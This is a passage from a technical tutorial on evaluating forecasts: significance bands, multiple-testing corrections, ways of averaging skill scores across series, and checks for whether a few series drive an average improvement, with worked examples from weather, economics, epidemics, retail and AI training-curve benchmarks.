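The bands also help locate an improvement that an overall average hides. In the comparison of economic models, the model with time-varying coefficients had an average MSE skill of only 1.8% for forecasts of the mean. Pohle and colleagues calculated bands for 24 combinations of three variables and eight horizons, using 116 quarters of forecasts. For the US central bank's main interest rate one quarter ahead, the MSE skill was 32%, with a band from 11% to 53%. The RMSE skill was 18%, with a band from 6% to 32%. For GDP growth at the same horizon, the MSE band ran from −12% to 23%, so it is unclear whether the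 model with time-varying coefficients is better.

In their other application, they compare Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model, with the ensemble forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which come from many runs of a physics-based model. EasyUQ, a statistical method, turned Pangu-Weather's single forecasts into probability forecasts. For European temperatures in 2022, the AI forecasts were significantly better up to about 100 hours ahead and significantly worse beyond about 150 hours. Between those lead times, the band included zero.

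They also drew a map with bands for 35,200 grid points, but describe it as exploratory. Their theory assumes a fixed number of skill scores and a growing number of time points, whereas the map has almost 100 grid points for each day of the year it covers.

Two methods can differ significantly in skill even when their intervals overlap. Suppose independent estimates give one method a skill of 10 ± 4% and another 16 ± 4%. The difference is 6 ± 5.7 percentage points, an interval that excludes zero. To compare two methods, evaluators should calculate the skill of one against the other and put an interval on that skill.

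### Corrected and raw p-values in published studies

Correcting for multiple testing can overturn a finding. *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?* (Qu, Timmermann and Zhu, 2020) examined monthly forecasts of 14 US economic variables from a Bloomberg survey of hundreds of forecasters, with more than 1,000 comparisons in some tests. Separate tests suggested that some forecasters could beat the simple average of their peers, but no meaningful evidence of this remained after correction.

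Their correction resembles the sup-t band, because it compares the largest standardized advantage with the largest that chance would produce. Even after this correction, the best forecasters still beat a simple autoregressive model, so the choice of baseline mattered here too.

Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Range Distillation*, follow Wilks's advice on their maps. They train weather models on more than 10,000 years of simulated climate and forecast weekly average temperatures four weeks ahead. At each grid point they run a paired test on the score differences, using the effective sample size to allow for autocorrelation, then apply Benjamini–Hochberg across the grid points to decide which ones to mark with dots. The scores measure the accuracy of probability forecasts rather than RMSE, but the procedure would be the same for squared errors.

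Their best model modestly but significantly outperforms ECMWF in North America and Eurasia, and does worse in Central Africa and over the tropical oceans. Because of the correction, readers can treat most of the dots as real differences.

The study's table of regional averages is less strict. It marks a result as significant when that result's own 95% interval excludes zero. The table has 42 main entries, for seven methods in six regions, so about two would be marked by chance if no method differed from climatology. Many more than two are marked, but any single result that is only just significant could still be due to chance.

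Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin report ten raw p-values from one-sided tests of daily share return forecasts against a forecast of zero. Two are significant at the 5% level, both with p = 0.0421, for the pretrained models Chronos on Amazon and Moirai-2.0 on Google. Neither remains significant after correction for multiple testing. Bonferroni would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.005, and Benjamini–Hochberg would require both to be below 0.010. If the ten tests were independent and no model had any skill, two or more would be significant about 9% of the time.

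The number of comparisons is also higher than ten. The study evaluated 11 models, and for each share the table of tests includes the one with the lowest error. Choosing a model because it had the lowest error and then testing it makes p-values too small.

The size of the improvement on Google is another reason for doubt. The skill score is 23% on mean absolute error, but the paper notes that models of share returns typically explain less than 1% of the variance, and explaining 1% would reduce RMSE by only 0.5%. The published errors and skill scores also imply that the zero forecast's error on Google was about 6% larger in the comparison with one model than with another, so the models may not have been scored on the same days.

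Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin acknowledge that their p-values are uncorrected and call the significant cases exploratory. That is reasonable for a small study if the rest of the paper is equally cautious, but in their results section they describe the same two cases as showing a signal "beyond what could be attributed to chance", which these p-values can't support. Their broader conclusion, that reliable improvements over the zero forecast are rare, doesn't depend on the correction.

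### Counting better, worse and undecided series

Evaluators often summarize the tests as a count, such as 22 series significantly better, 4 significantly worse and 74 undecided. If there were no real differences on any series, uncorrected tests would still show two or three as significantly better and two or three as significantly worse. The 22 are hard to explain by chance unless the series are strongly correlated, but the 4 could easily be false positives.

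The 74 non-significant results are the hardest to interpret, because they don't show that the forecasts are equally good. In the economic comparison by Pohle and colleagues, the average MSE skill of 1.8% was not significant, but its 90% interval ran from −14.4% to 18%.

An evaluator who wants to claim that a method makes no practical difference must first decide how small a difference is negligible. If differences of up to 2% either way are negligible, an interval from −1% to 1.5% supports the claim for that series, but an interval from −14% to 18% doesn't.

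The count also depends on the length of the test period. Suppose a method has a true RMSE skill of 10% on each of 100 series, and its errors have a 0.8 correlation with the baseline's. The table shows roughly how many series fall in each group with uncorrected tests at the 5% level.

| Independent time points per series | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 13 | 0 | 87 |
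| 60 | 26 | 0 | 74 |
| 120 | 46 | 0 | 54 |
| 270 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 520 | 97 | 0 | 3 |

The method is equally good in every row, but an analyst might report that it "improved 13% of series" with two years of monthly data and "improved 97%" with ten years of weekly data. If a retailer has long records for old products and short ones for new products, the count will make the method seem to work better on old products even when its skill is the same on both. Correcting for multiple tests widens this gap, since short series rarely produce very small p-values.

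On very long series, the test can detect very small improvements. With about 28,000 independent time points per series, it would detect a skill of only 1% on four out of five series. A count of significant results is easier to interpret if the evaluator groups the series by length and gives the typical skill score and interval width for each group.

The full set of p-values contains more information than the number of significant results. For series with no difference, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half exceed 0.5. If 30 of the 100 p-values are above 0.5, then at most about 60 series have no difference and at least about 40 have one. That is more than the 26 the tests identified, though we can't tell from this which the others are. The estimate is rough, particularly if the series are correlated.

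Finally, the skill scores of the significant series are too high on average. In the first row of the table, a series needs an average loss differential about 2.3 times its true expected value to reach significance. The 13 series that do are mostly ones where chance favored the method, so averaging their skill scores would give an improvement well above the true 10%.

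## Averaging skill across series

An average improvement should cover every series in the test, not just those with statistically significant differences. Different ways of calculating the average can give anything from a large improvement to a small loss for the same forecasts.

Let $b_i$ be the baseline's RMSE on series $i$, $m_i$ the method's RMSE, $r_i=m_i/b_i$ the error ratio and $k$ the number of series. If every series has the same number of forecasts, five common summaries are:

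| Summary | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled skill | $1-\sqrt{\sum m_i^2/\sum b_i^2}$ | How much lower is the RMSE of all the forecasts put together? |
| Ratio of mean RMSEs | $1-\sum m_i/\sum b_i$ | How much lower is the average RMSE? |
| Mean of skill scores | $1-\frac{1}{k}\sum r_i$ | What is the average percentage improvement per series? |
| Geometric mean skill | $1-\left(\prod r_i\right)^{1/k}$ | By what factor does the error typically change? |
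| Median skill | $1-\text{median}(r_i)$ | What happened on the middle series? |

Here are ten invented series, in order of size.

| Series | Baseline RMSE | Method RMSE | Error ratio | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 2 | 10 | 10.2 | 1.02 | −2% |
| 3 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 4 | 8 | 8.16 | 1.02 | −2% |
| 5 | 5 | 5.05 | 1.01 | −1% |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 7 | 4 | 4.08 | 1.02 | −2% |
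| 8 | 2 | 1.98 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 9 | 2 | 2.04 | 1.02 | −2% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | −1% |

The pooled skill is 38.2%, and the ratio of mean RMSEs gives 26.9%. The mean of the skill scores is 3.2%, the geometric mean skill is 4.2% and the median skill is −1.0%. An author could call almost any of these the "average improvement". Only three of the ten series improved, two of them by 1%.

### Why pooling follows the largest series

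The pooled error ratio is a weighted average of the squared error ratios:

$$\frac{\sum m_i^2}{\sum b_i^2}=\sum w_i r_i^2,\qquad w_i=\frac{b_i^2}{\sum b_j^2}$$

A series whose baseline error is ten times larger therefore gets 100 times the weight. Series 1 has a weight of 10,000/10,339, or 97%, so the pooled skill is almost the same as the 40% skill for series 1 alone. If the series have different lengths, each weight is also proportional to the number of forecasts in the series. In the ratio of mean RMSEs, the weights are proportional to $b_i$ rather than $b_i^2$, and series 1 gets 68% of the weight. In the mean of skill scores and the geometric mean, each series gets 10%.

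Weights based on size also depend on the units. Suppose series 1 is in kilograms and we convert it to tonnes. Its RMSEs become 0.1 and 0.06, the pooled skill falls from 38.2% to −0.9%, and the skill based on the ratio of mean RMSEs becomes −0.8%. The other three summaries stay the same.

In published results, the mean skill score can be lower or higher than the percentage reduction in the average error score. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, tested simple ways of linking separate forecasts into joint scenarios, on 14 datasets with three pretrained models. Their baseline treats all the forecasts as independent. Linking different variables reduced the average of one error score from 121.1 to 112.8 (6.8%), but the mean skill score was 4.2%. Linking neighbouring time points reduced the average of another score from 217.6 to 198.9 (8.6%),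 while the mean skill score was 19.6%.

In the first case, the forecasts must have improved more on the datasets with large scores than on the others, and in the second case less. Choi and colleagues state that their skill scores can't be recovered from the average scores, a useful warning to print next to such a table.

### Why the geometric mean suits ratios

Averaging ratios gives every series the same weight, but the arithmetic mean favours the baseline. A method that halves the error on one series and doubles it on another has an average skill of −25%. If the method and the baseline swap places, the ratios are 2 and 0.5 and the average skill is again −25%, so each forecast appears 25% worse than the other. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, use the same pair of ratios to show this bias.

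*How not to lie with statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986), a paper on comparing computers, recommends summarizing ratios with the geometric mean. The table uses the paper's example of three processors running two programs, which make up 60% and 40% of the work.

| | Processor X | Processor Y | Processor Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for program 1 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Time for program 2 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
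| Average ratio to X | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| Average ratio to Y | 1.40 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Average ratio to Z | 1.10 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Geometric mean time | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |
| Average time | 28 | 38 | 32 |

Arithmetic means of ratios make whichever processor is the reference appear fastest. Y appears fastest under geometric means regardless of the reference, because changing the reference divides all three means by the same number.

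The geometric mean is the exponential of the average log ratio:

$$\left(\prod r_i\right)^{1/k}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum \ln r_i\right)$$

Halving and doubling therefore cancel. In the ten-series example, the geometric mean ratio is 0.958. Swapping the baseline and the method gives 1/0.958, or 1.044, so the two results agree. The arithmetic mean ratio is 0.968 before the swap and 1.059 after it, but 1/0.968 is only 1.033, so those two results disagree.

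The geometric mean of a set of ratios is never above the arithmetic mean, so geometric mean skill is never below the mean of the skill scores. It also gives more credit for very large improvements. If a method's error ratio is 0.01 on one series out of 100 and 1 on the rest, the mean skill is 1% and the geometric mean skill is 4.5%. With the geometric mean, a series' units can't make it dominate, but an extreme ratio can still give it a lot of influence.

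The median avoids this, but it depends almost entirely on the middle of the list. In the example, it would still be −1.0% if series 1 had an error ratio of 0.01 or 0.98, or if the four series with ratios of 1.02 had ratios of 3. The median is useful next to a mean because a large gap between the two shows that the improvement is uneven.

### Take the ratio of averages within each series

Where the evaluator takes the geometric mean also matters. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* notes that Armstrong and Collopy recommended the geometric mean relative absolute error, which divides the method's error by the baseline's at every time point and takes the geometric mean of the ratios. It can't handle errors of exactly zero, and it gives little weight to rare large misses.

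Davydenko and Fildes show this with two invented methods. The first has normally distributed errors, while the second usually has smaller errors but occasionally has a very large one. The errors have equal variance, so the RMSE ratio is 1, but the geometric mean relative absolute error is 0.69, which makes the second method appear 31% better. When they slightly reduce the variance of the normal errors, the second method has a 10% higher RMSE but still appears 24% better on the geometric mean.

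They recommend calculating an ordinary average error for each series first, then the ratio, and only then the geometric mean across series. They use mean absolute error (MAE) and weight each series by its number of forecasts:

$$\text{Average relative MAE}=\exp\left(\frac{\sum n_i\ln r_i}{\sum n_i}\right)$$

The same formula works with RMSE. The log ratio can be biased when there are very few forecasts per series and one method's errors have heavier tails than the other's, but in their experiments the bias was negligible with more than four forecasts per series.

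The data come from a European manufacturer of household and personal care products. Software produced monthly demand forecasts for 412 products, and staff adjusted 69% of the 6,882 forecasts. The table compares the original and adjusted versions of the forecasts that staff changed.

| Measure | Software | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute percentage error | 47.9% | 56.9% |
| Median absolute percentage error | 25.0% | 20.0% |
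| MAE divided by average sales, averaged over products | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Mean absolute scaled error | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Average relative MAE | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The staff made the forecasts worse by the first measure and better by the second. Percentage errors divide by actual sales, so a small miss in a month with very low sales can produce a huge percentage. Davydenko and Fildes conclude that the adjustments reduced MAE by about 10% on average. Removing the most extreme 5% of products at each end hardly changed this result. But the average combines upward adjustments, which improved accuracy by only 4%, with downward ones, which improved it by 29%.

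### When large series should count more

Equal weights are wrong if errors on different series add up to a single loss. James Smith made this argument about computers in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (Smith, 1988), a reply to Fleming and Wallace. In the table of processors, Y has the lowest geometric mean but takes the longest in total. Smith calls the geometric mean consistent, but "consistently wrong". He proposes adding up the times before calculating the ratio.

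The forecasting equivalent is the ratio of mean errors. Suppose the ten series are products measured in the same units, and every unit of error costs the same in unsold stock or lost sales. A company should then care that the method cut the average error by 27%, even though nine products gained almost nothing. MAE is a better measure than RMSE here because the cost is proportional to the size of the error. Pooled skill fits best if the cost grows with the square of the error.

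If the cost per unit of error differs between products, the evaluator can multiply each product's errors by that cost before adding them up. Davydenko and Fildes mention profitability as one possible weight. If an error of one unit costs 1 cent for series 1 and €1 for the others, the baseline's total is €48.00 and the method's is €48.02. The improvement disappears because errors in series 1, the largest series, now add very little to the total.

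If costs are known, they determine how to weight the series, but a researcher testing whether a method will work on new series usually has no such costs. The size of a series is then a poor guide to how much evidence it provides, so equal weights are a more sensible default.

### Scaled errors

Dividing the errors by a typical error from earlier in the same series, suggested above for baselines with zero error, also removes the units. The mean absolute scaled error uses the naive forecast's MAE as the typical error. Davydenko and Fildes show that this measure is a weighted arithmetic mean of MAE ratios, so it is biased towards the baseline, like other arithmetic means of ratios.

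Evaluators can also average the scaled errors of both forecasts and then compare the averages. With $s_i$ as the typical earlier error, the skill is

$$1-\frac{\sum m_i/s_i}{\sum b_i/s_i}$$

This avoids dividing by the baseline's error on a single series, but the series no longer have equal weight. Each series' weight is proportional to $b_i/s_i$, the baseline's error in the test period divided by its error in the past. If a strike makes the baseline's error ten times its usual size on one of ten series, and the error stays at its usual size on the other nine, the affected series gets 10/19 of the weight, or 53%. Pooling the squared scaled errors would give it 92%.

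### Log transformation and epidemic forecasts

The evaluator can instead take the logarithm of the forecasts and outcomes before calculating errors. This differs from the geometric mean, which uses the logarithm of the error ratios. An error on the log scale is roughly a relative error, so an RMSE of 0.1 means a typical miss of about 10%, whether the values are in the tens or the thousands.

Epidemic forecasters disagree about which scale to use. They usually score probability forecasts with measures that generalize the absolute error, so places and weeks with many cases dominate the average. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) cites *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) for the view that this is desirable because it directs attention to the situations that matter most for public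 health. For a hospital that has to find beds, an error of 1,000 patients is worse than an error of ten.

Bosse and colleagues argue for scoring forecasts on the log scale as well as the original scale. Average scores on the original scale give little weight to predicting an upswing while case numbers are still low, when a warning would be valuable. They also penalize overestimating the growth rate more than underestimating it. If a forecaster overestimates the daily growth rate by 5 percentage points over 14 days, the forecast is about twice the actual number of cases. Underestimating it by the same amount gives about half the actual number, so the absolute error is only half as large. On the log scale, the absolute error is 0.7 in both cases.

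Applying the log transformation to forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub changed the rankings of models. It increased the penalty for missing the start of an upswing and reduced the penalty for failing to predict the downturn after a peak. The effect on rankings can be small elsewhere. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, a study of US hospital admissions, the top five teams in each season were the same on both scales.

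The choice of scale is likely to matter most when one location is much larger than the others or has much larger errors. *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes* reports scores on both scales for five cities. One of its models had an average error score above 4,000 cases around the epidemic peak in New York, which is large enough to dominate an average over the cities on the original scale.

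Logs can give small series too much weight. If counts vary like a Poisson variable, whose variance equals its mean, a series averaging 400 has a standard deviation of 20, or 5% of its mean, while a series averaging 4 has a standard deviation of 2, or 50%. The smaller series' errors on the log scale are therefore about ten times larger. Bosse and colleagues note that taking square roots instead would even out this variation. They add 1 to every count because the logarithm of zero is undefined, which also affects small series most. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* makes a simpler adjustment by scoring errors per head of population.

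With RMSE, the log transformation also changes which forecast is best. If sales are equally likely to be 1 or 100, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 50.5 when errors are measured on the original scale and 10 when they are measured on the log scale. A method designed to forecast average sales will therefore look worse on the log scale, even if its information is just as good.

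A geometric mean in an epidemic study doesn't necessarily give locations equal weight. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* divides a model's mean score by that of every other model and takes the geometric mean of these ratios across models. If the mean scores cover several regions, the regions with large counts still dominate every ratio.

### Skill from differences between places

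Pooling can even produce a positive skill score for forecasts that have no skill. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined two islands where temperatures vary unpredictably around a fixed mean, $+\alpha$ on one island and $-\alpha$ on the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The forecasts for each island are random draws from that island's climate. They contain no information about a particular day, so their skill should be zero.

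The event to forecast was a temperature above zero. Across both islands combined, this happens half the time, so the usual calculation uses a constant probability of 50% as the baseline. But if $\alpha$ is 1, the true probability is 84% on one island and 16% on the other. Forecasts close to these probabilities have a skill of about 46% on the Brier score, the mean squared error of probability forecasts. The skill increases with the difference between the islands' climates.

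RMSE has the same problem, as in the earlier example of a baseline that ignored the season. If $\alpha$ is 3, the random forecasts have an RMSE skill of 55% against a constant forecast of the overall mean, but −41% against each island's own mean. A geometric mean would not correct this, because the fault is in the baseline.

In their second experiment, the problem was weighting. The event was a temperature above 2, both islands had a mean of zero, and only the second island had useful forecasts. Hamill and Juras then increased the variability of the second island's weather. They used the equitable threat score, which for forecasts of an event is

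$$\frac{\text{hits}-\text{chance hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}+\text{false alarms}-\text{chance hits}}$$

where chance hits are the number expected from random forecasts.

| Standard deviation on island 2 | Score on island 1 | Score on island 2 | Average of the two | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.002 | 0.420 | 0.209 | 0.193 |
| 3 | −0.002 | 0.533 | 0.265 | 0.499 |

With a standard deviation of 3, the event was about ten times as common on island 2 as on island 1, and more than 98% of the hits came from island 2. The useless forecasts for island 1 therefore had almost no effect on the pooled score.

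Hamill and Juras found a similar effect in real forecasts of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day. They used 25 years of January and February forecasts on a 32 km grid covering the contiguous United States. The pooled score was about 0.415, but most grid points scored far lower. When they divided the grid into six groups by how often such rain falls, the average of the groups' scores, weighted by number of grid points, was about 0.28. Forecasts did best in the south-east and on the west coast, where heavy rain is common, and these places dominated the pooled score.

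The lower figure better describes the typical place. The pooled figure gives more weight to wetter places, which might suit someone planning for floods, but it also counts predicting more rain in those places as skill. Hamill and Juras warn that this extra skill can hide real differences between models.

Scoring groups separately leaves fewer forecasts in each group, and an average can be sensitive to outliers. Where there are too few data, they suggest changing the event to one that is equally common everywhere, such as temperature above the local median. They also advise checking that climatological forecasts score zero before evaluating anything else. The same check works for RMSE. An evaluator can use each series' historical average as the forecast, run the whole calculation, and see whether the average appears to have skill against itself.

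### A two-level average in practice

Tea Leaves, a November 2026 benchmark, uses a geometric mean at two levels. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected records of 682 AI training runs. Each record is a series of values of a performance measure during training. A forecaster sees the first 20% of a run, along with its settings and a description, and predicts the value at eight later points. The baseline repeats the last observed value.

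The error measure is MAE. Zhao and colleagues group the runs by type of training and source, take the geometric mean of the error ratios within each group, then take the geometric mean of the groups:

$$S=1-\exp\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ln r_i\right)$$

Here $G$ is the number of groups and $n_g$ the number of runs in group $g$. Weighting the groups equally keeps a source that published many runs from dominating the average, but it gives each run in a small group more weight than a run in a large one. Suppose the error ratio is 0.5 on all 100 runs of one group and 1 on all 25 of another. The two-level skill is 29%, while a single geometric mean over all 125 runs gives 43%.

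Zhao and colleagues explain the score with two runs. The baseline's MAE is 0.20 on both, while the forecaster's is 0.05 on one and 0.30 on the other. The ratios are 0.25 and 1.5, and their geometric mean is 0.61, a skill of 39%. Adding up the errors first gives 0.35/0.40 = 0.875, a skill of only 12.5%. The score is higher because the geometric mean rewards cutting an error to a quarter more than it penalizes a 50% increase. Differences in scale can't explain the gap, because the baseline's error is the same on both runs and the arithmetic mean of the ratios is also 0.875.

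In 17 of the 150 runs that used reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards, the series never changed after the forecast date, so the baseline was perfect and the ratio was unusable. Zhao and colleagues excluded these runs for every method. They also dropped invalid answers from language models. Counting these answers as equal to the baseline changed the strongest models' scores by at most 0.01, but lowered one of Gemini 3.8 Flash's scores from 0.60 to 0.56.

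The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, with LC-PFN, a neural network that extrapolates the curve without information about the experiment. The last column shows the skill of one against the other, calculated from their scores. This skill is approximate because the scores are rounded and each method is scored on its own valid answers.

| Runs | GPT-5.6 Sol | LC-PFN | GPT-5.6 Sol against LC-PFN |
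|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 66% | 66% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | 65% | 55% | 22% |
| Reinforcement learning | 35% | 13% | 25% |
| Runs shared by the public | 30% | 7% | 25% |

Both methods lose much of their skill on the harder runs, where measurements are noisy or sparse, but the language model's advantage over LC-PFN is about the same in the last three rows. Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic, had the highest skill on pretraining (70%) and reinforcement learning (43%). Its lead over LC-PFN on pretraining could be due to chance, according to the paper's bootstrap intervals.

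Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the error measure affected the results. Ranking 26 methods by RMSE instead of MAE gave almost the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.97. The top ranks were less stable, with the same three methods leading across MAE, RMSE and two other measures in only three of ten comparisons.

They then divided the pretraining and fine-tuning runs into four groups by LC-PFN's error. The strongest language models had errors 35% to 71% larger than LC-PFN's in the group where it did best, and 24% to 47% smaller in the other three. Part of this pattern is inevitable, because sorting runs by LC-PFN's error puts its lucky forecasts in the first group and its unlucky ones in the last. Sorting by something known before the forecast, such as how noisy the first 20% of the run was, would show more reliably where the language models help.

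## Finding out whether a few series drive the average

In the ten-series table, one series accounts for the whole improvement. This is easy to see in ten rows, but with 1,000 series an evaluator has to look for it. The checks below start with the quickest.

The first check is to sort the series by error ratio and plot the ratios on a logarithmic scale. If the improvement is broad, most of the curve lies below 1. If it is concentrated in a few series, the curve starts very low, rises steeply and then stays close to 1. Marking the short series helps, because their ratios vary most by chance and tend to collect at both ends of the curve.

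The second check compares the mean of the skill scores with their median. In the example, the mean is 3.2% and the median is −1.0%. A mean below the median is harder to interpret, because it may reflect only the bias of skill scores in short test periods.

The third is the share of series that improved, here three out of ten. If two forecasts are equally good, about half the series should improve by chance. The share doesn't measure the size of the changes, so a method could have a share of 70% even if it improved those series by only 0.1% each and doubled the error on the rest.

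*Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) describes an improvement that passes all three checks. The authors' company runs a marketplace for technical field work and forecasts the monthly value of the work each customer buys. Its existing method takes the value from the same month of the previous year and adjusts it for recent momentum. Across 1,887 customers, TimesFM 2.5, a pretrained model, had a mean scaled error 24% lower than the existing method's and a median scaled error 35% lower. TimesFM had the smaller error in 75% of 11,516 comparisons, each covering one customer and one forecast origin.

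They also redrew the customers at random 2,000 times. The company's method ranked 23rd of 25 in 1,992 of the redraws, so its poor result did not depend on a few customers. Weighting customers by sales volume raised it only to 20th.

LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, had a smaller error than the company's method in 65% of comparisons and a 17% lower mean scaled error, but on a further check its pooled absolute error was significantly higher. It increased the absolute error less often than it reduced it, but the increases were larger in total.

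### Each series' share of the gain

The next step is to calculate how much each series contributes. For pooled skill, a series' share is its reduction in squared error divided by the total reduction:

$$\text{share}_i=\frac{b_i^2-m_i^2}{\sum_j\left(b_j^2-m_j^2\right)}$$

If the series have different lengths, the evaluator uses each series' sum of squared errors in place of $b_i^2$ and $m_i^2$. For geometric mean skill, the share uses log ratios:

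$$\text{share}_i=\frac{\ln r_i}{\sum_j \ln r_j}$$

The table gives the share of series 1 under each average, and the average without it.

| Summary | All ten series | Share of series 1 | Without series 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled skill | 38.2% | 100.1% | −0.9% |
| Ratio of mean RMSEs | 26.9% | 101% | −0.9% |
| Mean of skill scores | 3.2% | 125% | −0.9% |
| Geometric mean skill | 4.2% | 118% | −0.9% |
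| Median skill | −1.0% | | −1.0% |

Without series 1, all four averages fall to about −0.9%. The geometric mean weights every series equally, but its positive result still depended entirely on series 1.

Shares can exceed 100% because gains and losses offset each other. The log ratio of series 1 is −0.511, and those of the other nine add up to +0.079, for a total of −0.432. Series 1 therefore has a share of 0.511/0.432, or 118%, and the other nine together have a share of −18%.

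When gains and losses nearly cancel, the shares become hard to read. If the gains add up to 50 and the losses to 49, the net gain is 1, so a series with a gain of 10 has a share of 1,000%. Dividing each gain by the sum of the gains alone, and reporting the losses separately, is clearer. Calculated this way, series 1 accounts for 96% of the gains in log terms.

### Removing one series, then several

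Leave-one-out analysis recalculates the average with each series left out in turn. A series is influential if removing it changes the average materially. In the example, removing series 1 lowers the geometric mean skill from 4.2% to −0.9%, while removing any other series raises it to between 4.6% and 4.9%.

Removing one series at a time can miss a small group that drives the average. Suppose the error ratio is 0.3 on five of 100 series and 1 on the rest. The geometric mean skill is 5.8%. Removing any one of the five lowers it only to 4.7%, but removing all five lowers it to zero.

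The evaluator should therefore also remove the $k$ most favourable series together. With the log ratios sorted from lowest to highest, the remaining skill is

$$S_{-k}=1-\exp\left(\frac{1}{n-k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n}\ln r_{(i)}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of series. A useful figure to report is the smallest $k$ that brings the skill to zero or below. In the ten-series example it is one. If every series improved by 12%, no number of removals would be enough.

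If the series fall into natural groups, such as weather stations in one region or products from one supplier, the evaluator should remove whole groups too. Ten stations hit by the same storm can together account for the average gain, even though removing any one of them would barely change it. One unusual month may also account for the gain on every series, and the 10% skill in the monthly sales example depended on January, so the evaluator should remove months one at a time as well.

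### Five series out of 1,001

A well-known example of a few series driving the average comes from the M-competition, which compared forecasting methods on 1,001 series in the early 1980s. In 1986, Zellner claimed that a Bayesian method was the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. According to *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, Chatfield re-examined the data in 1988 and found that five series dominated the RMSE rankings and the other 996 had little effect.

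*Forecasting and loss functions* (1988) similarly concludes that methods did well on MSE in the competition only because of a few series, and attributes this to differences in scale.

A ranking that depends on a few series is unlikely to hold on a new sample. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* tested this by ranking the competition's methods on separate samples of 18 to 21 series and comparing the rankings. The average correlation between rankings was 0.20 for RMSE, 0.53 for the geometric mean of relative absolute errors and 0.70 for the share of series on which a method beat persistence. For annual forecasts one year ahead, the paper estimates that ranking methods by RMSE would require 170 series to be as reliable as ranking them by that share on 18 series.

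However, rankings based on the share had a correlation of only 0.69 with a consensus of six error measures, compared with 0.89 for rankings based on the geometric mean, probably because the share ignores how large the improvements are.

### When dropping a few observations reverses a result

Economists have studied the same problem in other kinds of data. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) look for the smallest fraction of a dataset whose removal would reverse a study's conclusion. Trying every subset is impractical, because at one second per subset, checking all sets of four observations out of 400 would take over 33 years.

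Their approximation gives every observation a weight and calculates how much the result would change if that weight fell slightly. The largest effects identify the most influential observations, and rerunning the analysis without them shows whether the conclusion really reverses. An average of log ratios needs no approximation, because the $k$ series with the lowest ratios are always the most influential set of that size.

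Some prominent findings depend on a small fraction of the data. A study of Oregon's lottery for places in Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes, found that Medicaid improved several measures of health, with most p-values well below 0.01. But removing about 0.5% of the roughly 22,000 respondents reversed the sign of most of the estimates. In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one household out of 16,561 changed the sign of the estimated effect on business profit, although that estimate was not significant in the first place.

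Removing outliers beforehand does not guarantee a robust result. A study of cash payments to poor households in Mexico also estimated the effect on their better-off neighbours, after excluding neighbours with very high consumption. Broderick and colleagues found that dropping three more observations made that effect non-significant. The effect on the poor households was much more robust. In the last period studied, reversing its sign required dropping 697 observations, or 6.6% of the sample.

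Close rankings are especially easy to change by removing a few data points. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two AI models gave the better answer. Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed which model came first. In both votes, the model that moved into first place had lost to a much weaker one.

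These results don't mean that the original studies contained errors. Broderick and colleagues show that a conclusion can be fragile even when the statistical model is correct and there are no outliers, if the effect is small compared with the variation between observations. A small standard error doesn't rule out this fragility, because the standard error shrinks as the sample grows but the fragility doesn't. For normally distributed values, dropping the highest 1% lowers the mean by about 0.027 standard deviations at any large sample size. With 10,000 series, an average of only 0.02 standard deviations is significant at the 5% level, so dropping the best 100 series can turn a significant positive average negative.

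An improvement that is equal across all series can still fail a leave-k-out check. Suppose a method's true skill is 3% on each of 1,000 series, but the measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The best 100 scores will average about 29%, and removing them lowers the overall average from 3% to almost zero. An evaluator can allow for this by simulating series that all have the same true skill, using the standard errors from the real data, and running the same check on them. The gain is concentrated only if the real average falls much faster than the simulated one.

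Broderick and colleagues recommend keeping fragile results but treating them as less likely to apply to somewhat different populations. Similarly, a retailer should be cautious about a method whose average gain depends on ten products it doesn't sell.

### Trimming, clipping and grouping

Several methods limit the influence of extreme series, and they can give very different results. The table applies some of them to the ten-series example.

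| Treatment | Skill |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean, no treatment | 4.2% |
| Ratios limited to 0.01–100 | 4.2% |
| Ratios limited to 0.8–1.25 | 1.4% |
| Best and worst series removed | −0.7% |
| Median | −1.0% |
| Equal weight for series 1 and for the other nine together | 22% |

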